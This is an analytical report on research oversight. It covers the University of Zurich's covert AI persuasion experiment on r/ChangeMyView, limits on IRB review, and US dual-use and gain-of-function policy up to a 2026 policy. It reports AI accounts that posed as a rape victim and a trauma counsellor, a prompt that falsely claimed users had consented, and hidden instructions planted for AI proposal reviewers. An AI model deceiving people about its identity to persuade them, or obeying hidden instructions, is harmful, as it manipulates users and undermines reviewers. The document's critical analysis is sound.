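Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers linked to the University of Zurich used AI to argue with people on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with almost four million users. Members post an opinion, invite others to challenge it and award a "delta" to anyone who changes their mind. *Can AI Change Your View?*, the researchers' summary, describes three randomly assigned conditions. In the first, the AI saw only the post. In the second, it also received the poster's likely age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics, which another AI had inferred from up to 100 of their earlier posts and comments. In the third, the researchers used a model they had trained on comments that had won deltas.

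For each post, the system wrote 16 replies, and an AI judge picked the one to publish under an account that appeared to belong to a person. The researchers commented on 1,061 posts and analysed the 478 that nobody later deleted. Personalised replies won deltas 18 per cent of the time, generic ones 17 per cent and those from the specially trained model 9 per cent, compared with about 3 per cent for human commenters. Profiling the people who wrote the posts, the most intrusive part of the design, therefore made little or no measurable difference.

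Some comments also gave a false identity for the writer. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* mentions accounts that posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. Jaidka and Ahmed (2026), in *How Far Did They Go?*, analysed an archive of 1,532 of the comments and found that 43 per cent claimed some personal, professional or demographic identity. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reports that the prompt for the profiling AI falsely stated that the users had given informed consent, and added that the AI need not worry about ethics or privacy.

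Swiss rules applied to this study, not the Common Rule. The ethics committee of the University of Zurich's Faculty of Arts and Social Sciences considered the plan in April 2024 and called it "exceptionally challenging". It advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and comply fully with the platform's rules. The researchers wrote that the committee had "approved" the study, but the university told 404 Media that the committee's assessments are recommendations and not legally binding. The forum banned undisclosed AI comments, and the researchers later admitted breaking that rule. They told the moderators about the experiment only after it had ended.

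The main failure before the study began was therefore one of enforcement. The committee had noticed that the plan was unusual, and if its advice to obey the forum's rules had been binding, it would have prevented the experiment in that form. A stricter tier would have made no difference if the researchers could still ignore the outcome of the review. Responsibility was also unclear. According to Swissinfo's *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries*, the university said that the lead researcher had left in September 2024, before the experiment started, and that nobody at the university was working on it when it ran. This is hard to reconcile with the moderators' account that the university gave the principal investigator a formal warning.

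The misclassification came afterwards, when the university replied to the moderators' complaint that the study had produced important insights and that "the risks (e.g. trauma etc.) are minimal", so suppressing publication would be disproportionate. The researchers later decided not to publish. The bioethicist Samia Hurst, interviewed in Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025), used the same daily-life benchmark as the Common Rule. She thought that an AI posing as a trauma therapist would probably take the study out of the low-risk category, because people don't share traumatic events in everyday life. But a committee can only classify the study that researchers describe to it, and Hurst admitted that she might not have foreseen the false identities if she had sat on this one.

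A US board would have had more power, since HHS's text allows boards to demand changes or refuse approval. The study would also have been hard to exempt, because commenting on people's posts is an interaction, and the exemption for harmless behavioural experiments requires participants to agree beforehand that the researchers may mislead them. But a board could have rated the risk as minimal and waived consent.

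Some covert persuasion is less contentious. For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) paid 3,160 people to use a chatbot. For some of them, the chatbot quietly argued against their views on universal basic income whenever the subject arose naturally. The Yale and Columbia boards deemed the study exempt. If they used the exemption for harmless behavioural experiments, they must have treated eight weeks as "brief", which is a loose reading of the term. The hidden arguments moved opinion by only 0.034 standard deviations, about a tenth of the effect of one openly persuasive conversation. The participants had signed up to use the chatbot, and it did not pose as a rape victim, as a bot in the Zurich study did. A single tier for all covert AI persuasion would treat the two studies alike, although the risks to participants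 were very different.

### Harm to groups and bystanders

The Zurich experiment may also have harmed people the AI never argued with. In comments quoted by Retraction Watch, Sara Gilbert, research director of Cornell's Citizens and Technology Lab, asked whether members would still trust that they were talking to people, and whether the forum could function if they didn't. A reader who stops posting because any reply might come from a machine has lost something, even though they were never a subject of the experiment.

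That reader is a bystander harmed by how the researchers ran their study, but people can also be harmed by what researchers learn. If an algorithm trained on old medical records wrongly treats an ethnic group as low-risk, doctors may neglect members of that group who never appeared in the records. SACHRP thought the most important harms of AI research fall on groups in this way, and that most boards would read the instruction on long-range effects as forbidding them to weigh such harms. It cited genetic research at Arizona State University on samples from members of the Havasupai Tribe as evidence that groups can have concerns of their own about a study. Tribes are sovereign and may adapt the Common Rule for their communities, but most groups that researchers study have no such power.

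Boards can overlook bystanders because the rule requires them to weigh "risks to subjects". The instruction on long-range effects does not explain the oversight, because running the experiment, rather than applying its findings, damaged the Reddit forum. Elsewhere, HHS's text requires institutions to report unanticipated problems that involve risks to "subjects or others". Harm to outsiders is therefore covered once something has gone wrong, but it is not part of the test for approval.

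Defenders of the current limits can reply that boards exist to protect participants and are poorly equipped to judge effects on society. A board needs only five members, including one scientist, one non-scientist and one person from outside the institution. It may invite experts, but they cannot vote. The IRB chairs who split over the risk of an allergy test would probably disagree even more about how a study of welfare payments might influence policy. A board with authority over such effects could also block a study because its members feared the findings would help their political opponents. SACHRP partly agreed. It wanted federal officials to deal with harms that reach far beyond one institution, and warned that protection would be uneven if each institution handled them separately.

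This reply is persuasive about distant effects on policy but much weaker about bystanders. A board could have foreseen that Linux developers would spend time on fake patches, or that forum members might object to secret bots, and it could have asked them. Hurst suggested something similar for Zurich. Researchers who want to work in a school first get permission from its administration, and she thought the Reddit moderators had a comparable role. The Zurich committee has since said it will consult online communities before experiments of this kind.

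### Stanford's added layer

Stanford University tried giving the wider questions to a separate panel. Bernstein and colleagues (2021) describe the process in *Ethics and Society Review*. Researchers who applied to one of the university's AI grant programmes had to write a statement of the risks their project posed to society and how they would reduce them. A panel of academics from several fields then discussed the statement with them, and the programme released the money only after this process was complete. The panel could consider harms that the Common Rule excludes from IRB review, while researchers still had time to change their plans.

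The panel reviewed 41 proposals in its first year. Among the researchers who answered a survey, 58 per cent said the process had influenced their project's design, and all were willing to go through it again. This is good evidence that researchers found the review tolerable, but weaker evidence that it prevented harm, because it consists of their own accounts, without a comparison group. The panel's influence also depends on control of funding, so a similar panel at Cornell could not have stopped an experiment that Facebook ran and paid for itself.

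### Guidance in 2025 and 2026

More recent guidance is mostly meant to help existing boards. In 2025 Tamiko Eto and two colleagues proposed sorting AI studies by how far the technology has developed. Eto, Miller and colleagues (2026) set out the approach in a policy brief, *Streamlining IRB Review of AI Human Subjects Research (AIHSR)*. A board would apply different safeguards at each of three stages. In discovery, developers look for patterns in human data. In validation, they compare the system's output with real outcomes without letting it affect anyone's care. In deployment, the system begins to influence decisions about people.

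The framework proposed by Eto and colleagues would help a board avoid treating an early analysis of old scans like a trial in which software chooses treatments. They also recognise that AI shifts risk from research subjects to the larger populations affected by its decisions. But the framework cannot give a board new legal powers, so a board that follows it must still leave the long-range effects of the knowledge gained from the research out of its decision, even when the project reaches deployment.

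*Aligning U.S. IRBs with Emerging EU AI Research Standards* (2026) summarises for American boards two documents that European bodies published in spring 2026. In April the European Data Protection Board opened a consultation on how privacy law applies to scientific research. Its draft lists adherence to ethical standards among six signs that a project is genuine research, and treats review by an ethics committee as evidence of that adherence. In May a forum of EU member states and research organisations issued the third version of its guidelines on generative AI in research. These guidelines are not binding and address researchers, their institutions and funders, but not ethics committees.

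The summary comes from a newsletter that promotes Eto's framework, so it has an interest in finding a gap that the framework could fill. Still, it makes the specific complaint that neither European document explains how a committee should decide whether a particular AI study is acceptable. The May guidelines warn that applicants may hide instructions to an AI reviewer inside their proposals, and the newsletter urges boards that use AI to screen studies to adopt a policy against this. Without such protection, a researcher could influence how a study is classified with text that no human board member would see.

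## What did dual-use oversight by lists miss?

An IRB is not allowed to count the long-range effects of a discovery among the risks of a study. Dual-use oversight exists to consider some of those effects, because a published result can help someone do harm whatever its author intended. But for years, US policy required this oversight only for certain experiments on a short list of microbes and toxins.

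### From mousepox to a list of 15

In 2001, Australian scientists trying to control wild mice reported that they had accidentally made a much deadlier mousepox virus, which killed even some vaccinated mice. Mousepox does not infect people, but it is related to smallpox, and the paper raised fears that ordinary pest-control research could show someone how to make a weapon. Those fears grew later that year, when someone mailed anthrax to American politicians and journalists.

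In 2004 a National Academies committee chaired by the geneticist Gerald Fink proposed a system of review in *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism*, usually known as the Fink report. The committee identified seven "experiments of concern": those that would defeat a vaccine, make a microbe resistant to drugs, more virulent, more transmissible, able to infect new hosts or harder to detect, or help turn an agent into a weapon. It defined them by their effects rather than by a list of named microbes. The mousepox result would have fitted at least two of the descriptions.

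The list of agents came later, after a dispute over bird flu. According to the National Academies' *Dual Use Research of Concern in the Life Sciences* (2017), the government set up the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity in 2005, and in 2007 the board narrowed the concern to a small class of work it called dual use research of concern (DURC). In December 2011 the board reviewed two papers on altered avian influenza viruses and unanimously recommended withholding parts of the methods, which the government had no power to enforce. In March 2012 the board voted to publish revised versions of both papers, one of them by 12 votes to 6, and the government announced its first DURC policy at the same time.

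The policy on dual use research of concern (DURC) required review only when a project involved both one of 15 listed agents and toxins and one of seven kinds of experiment, which differed slightly from the Fink report's. Reviewers then judged whether the project's results could be "directly misapplied" to do serious harm, and it counted as DURC only if they could. The policy did not require this judgement for projects outside the lists.

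A companion policy in 2014 gave research institutions some of the oversight work. Researchers had to flag their own projects, a committee at the institution assessed them, and the funder approved a plan to reduce the risk. A plan could include leaving details out of a publication, but as of June 2017 no agency had reported one that did.

This system would not have covered the mousepox experiment even if a federally funded American laboratory had run it, because mousepox was not among the 15 agents and the researchers had not expected the result.

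### Adding expected outcomes

In 2014, after safety lapses at federal laboratories, the government paused funding for some gain-of-function research (work that gives an organism a new or enhanced ability) on influenza, SARS and MERS viruses. The pause ended in 2017, when the health department (HHS) adopted a framework for reviewing research on "enhanced potential pandemic pathogens" before funding it.

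The 2017 framework defined the pathogens it covered by their properties instead of listing them. GAO's *Public Health Preparedness* (2023), a report by the audit office of the US Congress, describes how it worked. A potential pandemic pathogen was one likely to spread uncontrollably among people and cause serious illness or death, and an enhanced one had been made more transmissible or virulent. If a funding agency "reasonably anticipated" that a proposal would create, transfer or use an enhanced pathogen of this kind, it had to refer the proposal to a review group in the department, but it did not have to follow the group's recommendation. The framework did not cover natural pathogens, disease surveillance or vaccine production.

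GAO found no standard for what "reasonably anticipated" meant. One expert told GAO that some people might take the phrase to mean more likely than not, and others to mean certain. A proposal with a 60 per cent chance of producing an enhanced pathogen would go to the review group under the first reading but not the second. Officials at the National Institutes of Health (NIH) considered the criteria clear, but the NIH institute that funds most of this work had told its staff, in its own written guidance, to refer doubtful cases. By September 2022 the group had reviewed three proposals, all on influenza.

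The framework also left room to dispute whether a starting virus counted as a potential pandemic pathogen. NIH officials told GAO that a grant for research on bat coronaviruses fell outside the framework, partly because nobody had shown that the newly found viruses could infect people, so they were not potential pandemic pathogens. The officials also did not expect the experiments to make the viruses more dangerous to people.

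In May 2024 the White House issued a policy meant to replace all of these rules. The Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* (2025) describes its two categories. Category 1 kept the combination of agents and experiments but extended it to every select agent, meaning every pathogen or toxin whose possession federal law restricts. Category 2 covered any enhanced pandemic pathogen "regardless of its progenitor agent", which undercut the argument about starting material. Category 2 also lowered the required severity from high virulence to moderate or severe disease, and added experiments that help a pathogen overcome existing immunity. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2025) welcomed the policy as a strong step towards preventing accidents and misuse.

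| Policy | Agents covered | Expected result that triggers review | Work covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 and 2014 | 15 listed agents and toxins | One of seven listed effects | Federally funded projects, and other work on listed agents at institutions with federal life sciences funding |
| 2017 framework | No list | A more transmissible or virulent pathogen that could cause a pandemic | Proposals for HHS funding |
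| 2024, Category 1 | All select agents and toxins, and some other dangerous pathogens | One of a list of experimental outcomes | Federally funded research |
| 2024, Category 2 | No list | A pandemic pathogen that is more transmissible, more virulent or better able to overcome immunity | Federally funded research |

### Horsepox and the unlisted agent

In 2016 the virologist David Evans and his team at the University of Alberta rebuilt the horsepox virus, which scientists believed extinct. The experiment worried biosecurity experts because it suggested that someone might also be able to recreate smallpox, a related virus. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2018) used it to illustrate weaknesses in the policies on dual-use research of concern (DURC).

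US policy did not apply because the work took place in Canada with private money from an American company. It probably would not have applied even if the work had been done in the United States with a federal grant. NTI, a non-profit organisation that works on nuclear and biological threats, pointed out that horsepox was not among the 15 agents on the DURC list. The policy's seven types of experiment included recreating an extinct agent, as Evans's team had done, but only if the agent was one of those 15. The 2024 policy adopted the whole select agent list, but NTI noted that horsepox was missing from that list too.

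A case study from Pandora Report (2024), a biodefence newsletter, concluded that biosecurity policies would not have applied to the synthesis as written, but that biosafety and ethics rules probably would have led to a review. A biosafety committee mainly considers whether people in and around a laboratory could catch an infection. It would have discussed misuse only if its institution had chosen to go beyond federal policy. Institutions could do so, according to ASPR's *Dual Use Research of Concern Oversight Policy Framework*, but the extra reviews had no federal oversight. A careful committee could therefore have approved the experiment as safe without anyone considering whether someone could misuse the published results.

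### Private money

Private funding leaves far more than one experiment outside oversight. The Congressional Research Service cites an estimate by the consulting firm Gryphon Scientific that a quarter of US research on human pathogens happens in the private sector. Much of that research may be harmless, and White House officials could not tell the Government Accountability Office how much work on enhanced pandemic pathogens was privately funded.

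This exclusion arose because the government relied on grant conditions, and replacing lists with outcomes did not remove it. Neither the list-based policy of 2014 nor the 2017 framework covered a company that took no federal money. The 2014 policy was broader for universities that took federal life sciences money, because it covered their work on the 15 agents whoever paid for the project, whereas the framework covered only proposals for HHS funding.

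The gap also has a legal cause. The National Academies noted that the First Amendment strongly limits the government's power to restrict the communication of results it did not fund. The amendment is less of an obstacle to controls on the experiments themselves, and in 2023 both GAO and the biosecurity advisory board recommended extending oversight to some private research, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Oversight of Laboratory Biosafety and Biosecurity*.

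### Results nobody expected

The 2012 policy and the 2017 framework both relied on reviewers to forecast an experiment's results. A reviewer could apply the rule correctly by reasonably forecasting a harmless result, and the project would still be in the wrong tier if the experiment produced a dangerous one.

The National Academies thought researchers could in principle identify such work when they came across an unusual finding partway through, and that acting then was better than waiting until publication. But review under the 2017 framework took place before funding. HHS officials told GAO only that they "may" require agencies to report unexpected outcomes from research that the review group had approved. Such a requirement would not have covered a project that was never sent to the group because nobody expected trouble.

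After a progress report on the bat coronavirus grant mentioned altered viruses, NIH made further funding conditional on stopping the work if those viruses grew more than a set amount. Such a condition depends on the experiment's results, so it can correct a mistaken forecast, but only if the researchers report promptly and the funder reads the reports.

### The Boston University dispute

In October 2022 a Boston University team posted a paper about a hybrid of the original Covid virus and the Omicron variant. Newspapers reported that scientists had created a deadly new strain. NIH publicly criticised the university for not consulting it, and people then argued about whether any federal rule had required the university to.

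The lists clearly did not cover the Boston experiments. No coronavirus was among the 15 DURC agents. The government had kept the Covid virus off the select agent list because listing it would have slowed testing and treatment during the pandemic. It had listed only hybrids of the Covid virus with the earlier SARS virus, and GAO confirmed that the Boston hybrid was not one of them. The university's biosafety committee and the city's public health commission had both approved the experiments.

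It was much less clear whether the 2017 framework applied. The team's director, quoted in Offord's *US Agency to Look into Project on Modified Coronavirus*, called the reporting rules "a murky world". Part of the uncertainty concerned money. The paper acknowledged five NIH grants, but the university said it had paid for the experiments itself. Lauer (2022), writing for NIH, asked the university to explain the citations. Waters (2022) replied for the university that the team should not have cited three of the grants, because the work was outside their scope, but had been right to acknowledge two that paid for shared equipment. Waters also confirmed that the team had used a laboratory system developed partly with one of the three out-of-scope grants. Federal money had therefore helped make the experiments possible, even if, by the university's account, it had not funded them. The letters dealt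 with how to cite the grants and did not settle whether the framework applied.

People also disagreed about whether the hybrid was an enhanced pathogen. In mice it was less deadly than the original virus but more deadly than Omicron, so the answer depended on the comparison. The results could not settle the matter, because the framework's test was what reviewers should have anticipated before the experiment. Zimmer and Mueller (2022) reported in *The New York Times* that Syra Madad, a member of the biosecurity advisory board, thought the study met the criteria for review. The virologist Jesse Bloom did not consider it particularly risky, because the virus circulating among people had already evolved well beyond the strains in the experiment. If Bloom was right, the study may have missed a required review even though it was not dangerous enough to need one.

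Federal agencies had treated similar work inconsistently. Scientists at the Food and Drug Administration had published a study using comparable hybrids a month earlier. The agency said the framework did not apply because its scientists wanted to understand the virus, not to make it more potent. That defence is weak because the framework depended on the result reviewers could anticipate, whatever the scientists wanted. NIH had also reviewed proposals from a Texas team that made related hybrids, but it did not send them to the department's review group or explain why. Outside experts considered the Texas work less risky than Boston's, which may have been the reason.

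### The burden on harmless work

In 2017 the National Academies concluded that the existing US system probably missed some risks and restricted some research too much. Its definition of dual-use research of concern (DURC) missed security concerns in newer fields such as synthetic biology, genome editing and computational modelling. Its rules might also constrain research on select agents and possible pandemic pathogens more than security required. The committee based these findings on expert presentations and discussion. It did not count the errors, which would have been difficult because the United States had no comprehensive system for reporting laboratory incidents.

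Undark's *The Long, Contentious Battle to Regulate Gain-of-Function Work* describes the burden on three researchers. The virologist Christopher Brooke recalls that a grant for work on a low-risk influenza strain was on hold for a few months. Andrew Pekosz had to stop all laboratory work on seasonal influenza, and suspected that reviewers had mistaken it for something dangerous. The virologist Seema Lakdawala received a shipment of weakened avian influenza viruses at the University of Pittsburgh in 2017. Biosafety officers decided they were select agents and brought the police to confiscate them. Lakdawala hired a lawyer, and said the university eventually accepted that the viruses were not dangerous. The university told Undark that it had followed all appropriate protocols.

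The longest delay in Undark's account came from the 2017 framework. A scientist who asked to remain anonymous applied to NIH in February 2022 to study mutations in a weakened Covid virus. The team argued that its virus could not compete with circulating strains, but NIH sent the proposal for special review. The team spent hundreds of hours on paperwork and learned in July 2024 that the reviewers had rejected the proposal, partly because so much time had passed that the results might no longer be useful. Michael Imperiale, a former member of the biosecurity advisory board, could not tell from the scientist's description whether the work was of concern, but he was sure the review had taken too long.

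These are the researchers' own accounts, and people whose work regulators have delayed are likely to think it harmless. The accounts also don't show that lists are the main cause of needless burden. Only Lakdawala's case depended on a list, and the error was in how officers applied it. The anonymous team's delay began with a disagreement about what its virus could do, the kind of question the 2017 framework required reviewers to answer.

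### The case for lists

A list lets a researcher find out quickly and easily whether a rule might apply. *Understanding biosafety practitioner perspectives* (Gillum, Knight and Vogel, 2025) describes an October 2024 workshop that showed the need for this. Forty-five biosafety officers, compliance staff and researchers discussed the 2024 policy and complained that words such as "likely", "directly" and "reasonably" were unclear. Some feared that two institutions would apply the same rules in opposite ways. One worried about having to review routine work on every *E. coli* strain on campus. That fear was probably misplaced, because Category 1 still depended on the agent, and ordinary *E. coli* is not a select agent. But if specialists could misread the policy so badly, many researchers would probably have done the same. The organisers had invited the participants, and the policy was not yet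 in force, so the workshop is evidence of confusion and not of actual errors.

Lists are also easier to enforce. The select agent programme is set out in law and applies whoever pays for the research. It had 226 registered organisations and 8,599 registered people, according to its 2023 report. Inspectors can check what a laboratory holds, and the government can fine those who break the rules. Because the law restricts viruses by name, people can also know in advance what it covers. The DURC policies, by contrast, relied mainly on the threat of losing federal funding, and the National Academies doubted that violations would bring any other penalty.

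A list gives researchers less to argue about. The Food and Drug Administration could defend its coronavirus study by describing what its scientists intended, but a laboratory that held an unregistered select agent could not defend itself that way. Borderline cases still cause arguments, as Lakdawala's weakened viruses did. A researcher can also avoid a list by choosing a close relative of a listed agent, though nothing suggests that Evans's team chose horsepox for that reason.

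One workshop participant wanted a list because people need guidance, but feared that everything outside it would become "automatically okay". The 2024 policy was meant to address both concerns by keeping a list in Category 1 and adding a category without one. Institutions had little chance to learn whether the combination worked, because in May 2025, the day before the policy was due to take effect, a presidential order directed agencies to revise or replace it.

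## What changed when the United States defined dangerous research by outcome?

When President Trump halted the 2024 dual-use policy in May 2025, he also created a new category called dangerous gain-of-function (DGOF) research. His order, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (White House, 2025), applied the category to research on any infectious agent or toxin that aimed at or achieved one of seven outcomes, such as drug resistance or easier spread, and could have "significant societal consequences". The order did not list microbes or define "significant societal consequences".

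The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025) noted that the seven outcomes were similar to the experiments that earlier policies classed as dual use research of concern (DURC). Dropping the list of agents was the larger change, because the list had kept most microbiology outside the oversight system. Agencies also had to suspend funding for dangerous gain-of-function research immediately, while White House officials wrote a replacement policy.

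### Forty suspended projects

The National Institutes of Health (NIH) announced its suspensions on June 18, 2025. NIH's *Terminating or Suspending Dangerous Gain-of-Function Research* (2025) gave grant holders twelve days to search their own work for projects that met the definition. The agency said it would not consider exceptions, although the order let agencies make exceptions if they reported them to the White House.

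By mid-July NIH had suspended about 40 projects. Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese translation of a *Science* report, gives the number as 40 and describes about half as tuberculosis research. The Treatment Action Group (2025), which campaigns for research on tuberculosis and HIV, put the total at more than 40, including at least 22 tuberculosis awards. It also reports, citing *Science*, that a letter from NIH's principal deputy director, Matthew Memoli, flagged another 172 awards for possible suspension.

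Memoli and NIH scientists disagreed about how to draw up the list. In NIH's account, reproduced in OncoDaily's *The Full List of Potential dGOF Projects was Ordered for Pause*, staff at its infectious disease institute first identified every project that could meet the definition, then removed the ones they decided did not meet it. NIH called this second step inappropriate, and Memoli ordered the staff to submit the full list for a temporary pause. According to the Treatment Action Group, which cites *The Washington Post*, Memoli added nearly a dozen tuberculosis studies that NIH reviewers had considered safe.

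NIH therefore paused research that might turn out to be DGOF research, although the order required agencies to suspend only research that was. Pausing all the doubtful cases is a reasonable response to a vague definition if the pause is short. The order gave officials 120 days to write the new policy, until early September 2025. They took until July 2026, and the 40 projects were still on hold then.

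The Treatment Action Group argues that the tuberculosis studies posed no substantial risk to the public. NIH had flagged twelve of them under the outcome that covers drug resistance and evading detection. Most of the suspended studies used common techniques to find the genes that help the bacterium resist antibiotics, survive treatment or evade the immune system, and others tried to weaken it. The group mainly argues that patients already have drug-resistant tuberculosis and that researchers have to study it to overcome it. Tuberculosis killed 1.3 million people in the year before the suspensions, so delaying the research could also lead to deaths.

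This is a good argument about danger, but it does not settle whether the studies met the definition. A laboratory that exposes bacteria to a drug and grows the survivors has produced a resistant strain, whatever its purpose. Whether the work counted as DGOF research then depended on its possible consequences for society. According to Huxiu's translation, experts do not usually expect tuberculosis to cause a dangerous epidemic, because it spreads slowly and antibiotics can treat it. The slow spread is the stronger reason, since antibiotics are less reassuring when the experiment concerns resistance to them. The researchers could also have pointed to the opening of the order's definition, which refers to "enhancing its pathogenicity or increasing its transmissibility", because a drug-resistant bacterium does not necessarily cause worse disease or spread more easily.

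Some of the other suspensions are harder to defend. Huxiu's translation describes projects that studied antibodies against deadly viruses without using pathogens directly. If that description is right, these projects contained no agent that could become more dangerous, and NIH misapplied the definition. In July 2025, the American Society for Microbiology led a letter objecting that research covered by the pause was already subject to a high level of review.

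### The case for the order

Supporters of the order worried mainly about rare disasters. The White House warned that unrestricted DGOF research could cause "widespread mortality". It accused the Biden administration of lax oversight and of funding research in China and elsewhere without a reasonable expectation that anyone would enforce safety rules. According to the Washington Examiner's *NIH terminates risky ‘gain of function’ research ‘effective immediately’*, Senator Rand Paul welcomed NIH's action. Paul had repeatedly introduced bills to create an independent agency to review risky projects before they received federal money.

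This complaint has some support, because so few proposals had reached the 2017 framework's review group. The small number could mean that dangerous proposals are rare or that agencies were failing to recognise them.

Some people who favoured tighter control had doubts about the order. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch had long called for more oversight because a laboratory experiment might start a pandemic, but the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health described his support for the order as cautious. NTI's *Executive Order on Safety and Security in Biological Research Holds Promise* welcomed some of the measures and warned that others threatened research that is needed to prepare for pandemics.

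### The four tiers of the July 2026 policy

*United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) is dated July 20, and the White House released it on July 28. It replaced all the earlier dual-use policies, so DURC is no longer a separate category for federal funders. The select agent programme continues because it rests on a statute. The new policy has four tiers.

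| Tier | What puts a project in it | Federal funding |
|---|---|---|
| DGOF research | It seeks, achieves or has "a substantial risk of achieving" one of seven outcomes, and could have significant negative societal consequences | Prohibited |
| Potential DGOF research | It "could potentially result in" one of the same outcomes, and could have the same consequences | Allowed after an independent body has reviewed it to make sure it is not DGOF research |
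| Research involving countries or entities of concern | It takes place in a country of concern, or abroad at an institution or by a person of concern | Prohibited |
| Other risky international research | It could reasonably pose a threat to health, safety and security, and takes place in a country with inadequate oversight | Allowed only after an assessment of the threat and of the institution's ability to oversee the work |

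The ban on research involving entities of concern applies regardless of an experiment's outcome. A study of harmless pond algae would lose its federal funding if a laboratory in a country of concern carried it out. The ban is over-inclusive if the tier is meant to measure the danger of the experiment, but it appears to have been written more out of concern about whether American officials could supervise the work. The policy also requires the government to publish the names of the entities, so it still relies partly on a list.

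The two DGOF tiers share these seven outcomes:

- making the agent's effects more harmful
- disrupting a useful immune response to the agent, or the effectiveness of a vaccine
- making the agent resistant to useful drugs or other treatments, or harder to detect
- making it more stable, more transmissible or easier to disseminate
- changing which species or tissues it can infect
- making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it
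- creating or recreating an eradicated or extinct agent

A footnote includes the creation of mirror organisms in the first outcome. These are hypothetical microbes built from mirror images of the molecules found in natural life, and according to Huxiu's translation, they could in theory threaten all living things. No government has passed a law against this research, and some scientists think a ban is premature. The footnote is an unusual attempt to deal with a new harm before anyone can cause it, by naming the harm explicitly instead of relying on reviewers to recognise it from the general wording.

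The outcomes can cover harmless research. A biological agent is any microorganism, infectious material or toxin that can harm a living organism or spoil food, water or equipment, which includes bread mould. "Altering" the range of hosts could also include making a virus less able to infect people, which is one way to weaken it for a vaccine. The test of "significant negative societal consequences" therefore has to screen out most of the harmless work.

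The policy defines significant consequences as substantial negative effects on a critical area such as public health, agriculture, the economy, national security or the environment. Examples include a surge in hospital admissions that impairs the health system, and lost trade in an important farm commodity. Smaller effects in several areas can together count as significant. The definition also covers an "information hazard", so a publication may qualify even if no microbe escapes. But it explains "significant" mainly with the word "substantially", and gives no number of deaths or amount of money.

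Likelihood is also poorly defined. Under the policy, a result "has the potential" to happen if relevant experts would expect it with "a non-trivial likelihood", which excludes results that are technically possible but highly unlikely. But neither DGOF tier uses the phrase "has the potential". Reviewers presumably have to treat "could potentially result in" as equivalent, and they have no guidance on how much greater a "substantial risk" must be. Suppose an experiment has a 3 per cent chance of making a virus more transmissible. One reviewer may consider that highly unlikely and let the project go ahead, while another sends it for independent review. At 30 per cent, they may disagree about whether to review the project or ban it.

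### Two projects under the definition

Researchers must first state in writing whether their own proposal is DGOF or potential DGOF research, and their institution must confirm the statement. If it may be either, the researcher and an institutional committee of at least five members analyse the risks and benefits, and the funding agency checks their analysis. A single national body then reviews the potential DGOF proposals that an agency is considering funding.

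Suppose a researcher grows a common skin bacterium with an antibiotic and studies the survivors to learn how it becomes resistant. The bacterium can infect wounds, so it is a biological agent, and the experiment deliberately seeks resistance to a useful treatment. The classification now depends entirely on the consequences. If the same resistance is already common in hospitals, an escaped strain would change very little, and a sensible reviewer would leave the project outside both DGOF tiers.

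A more cautious reviewer might conclude that the strain "could" escape, spread from ward to ward and overwhelm hospitals. The project would then skip the middle tier, because it seeks the outcome on purpose, and count as DGOF research, which no federal agency could fund. A single disputed judgement can move harmless work from no restriction to a ban on federal funding. An unsure reviewer could avoid this by sending the project to the national body, which Huxiu's translation describes as the route for doubtful cases.

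Suppose a team wants to make a deadly bird flu virus spread more easily between mammals, so that health officials know which mutations to watch for. Because the team is seeking greater transmissibility and the virus could start a pandemic, reviewers should easily agree that the project is prohibited. But the team might instead describe much the same experiment as a study of how the virus adapts to mammals, without aiming for any particular change. Reviewers would then have to decide whether greater transmissibility was a substantial risk or only a possibility. If they decided it was only a possibility, the project could go for review.

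In either case, reviewers are also supposed to weigh any contribution to vaccines or other countermeasures against the possible harm, according to a footnote in the policy's definition of DGOF research. Reviewers who agree about the danger of the flu project could still put it in different tiers if they disagree about how useful its results would be.

The new definition corrects some errors of the old lists. If the horsepox synthesis had been federally funded, it would have fallen under the outcome covering extinct agents, and reviewers could have considered the risk that publishing it would help someone recreate smallpox. The mousepox virus would also qualify as a biological agent, because it harms animals. But a reviewer of the Australian team's plan would probably still have missed the danger, because the scientists themselves did not expect it.

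The policy also reaches some privately funded work. A university that takes federal life sciences money must check all its life sciences research against the definitions and report any DGOF or potential DGOF research that others pay for. An institution that takes no such money is only "strongly encouraged" to adopt similar procedures, although failing to do so may affect its chances of federal funding later. The order had called for a strategy on privately funded research within 180 days. More than a year later, the policy still left further controls for a working group to explore.

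### Work done only on a computer

Purely computational research is exempt from the prohibition unless it involves an entity of concern. The exemption covers software and models, including those that researchers use "to design novel forms of biological agents". The policy applies once a proposal includes plans to create or modify a dangerous agent, even if the design came from a computer.

Under the exemption for computer-based work, a team could use federal money to design a more dangerous virus and publish the design without breaching the funding ban. The agency would have to refuse federal money to a team that wanted to build the virus, but a privately funded laboratory would not need to apply for it. The exemption is also hard to reconcile with the test of societal consequences, which treats dangerous information as a possible harm.

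There are good reasons not to cover all biological research done on computers. A design on a computer cannot infect anyone, and many designs would fail in a laboratory. Biologists also do a huge amount of harmless research on computers, and reviewing all of it could leave committees with less time for dangerous experiments. But these reasons support a narrow rule for the most dangerous designs at least as well as they support a general exemption. The policy instead called for the White House science office to convene a group to monitor developments in biology and artificial intelligence.

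### Do reviewers agree about outcomes?

Without a list, oversight depends heavily on whether different reviewers reach similar conclusions about the same project. *Mapping variation in dual use risk assessments of synthetic biology projects* (2025) describes a test of this by researchers at Stanford University and the iGEM Foundation, which runs an annual competition for student teams that engineer organisms. The researchers surveyed 18 people experienced in assessing biological risks and 49 recent competitors between July and November 2021.

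Participants assessed up to four real projects from past competitions. The projects concerned insect vectors, immune escape, unusual amino acids and the psychedelic drug psilocybin. None involved a listed agent or experiment, so federal policy did not require a review. The researchers had used a pilot survey of other experts to select projects that raised enough concern to deserve one.

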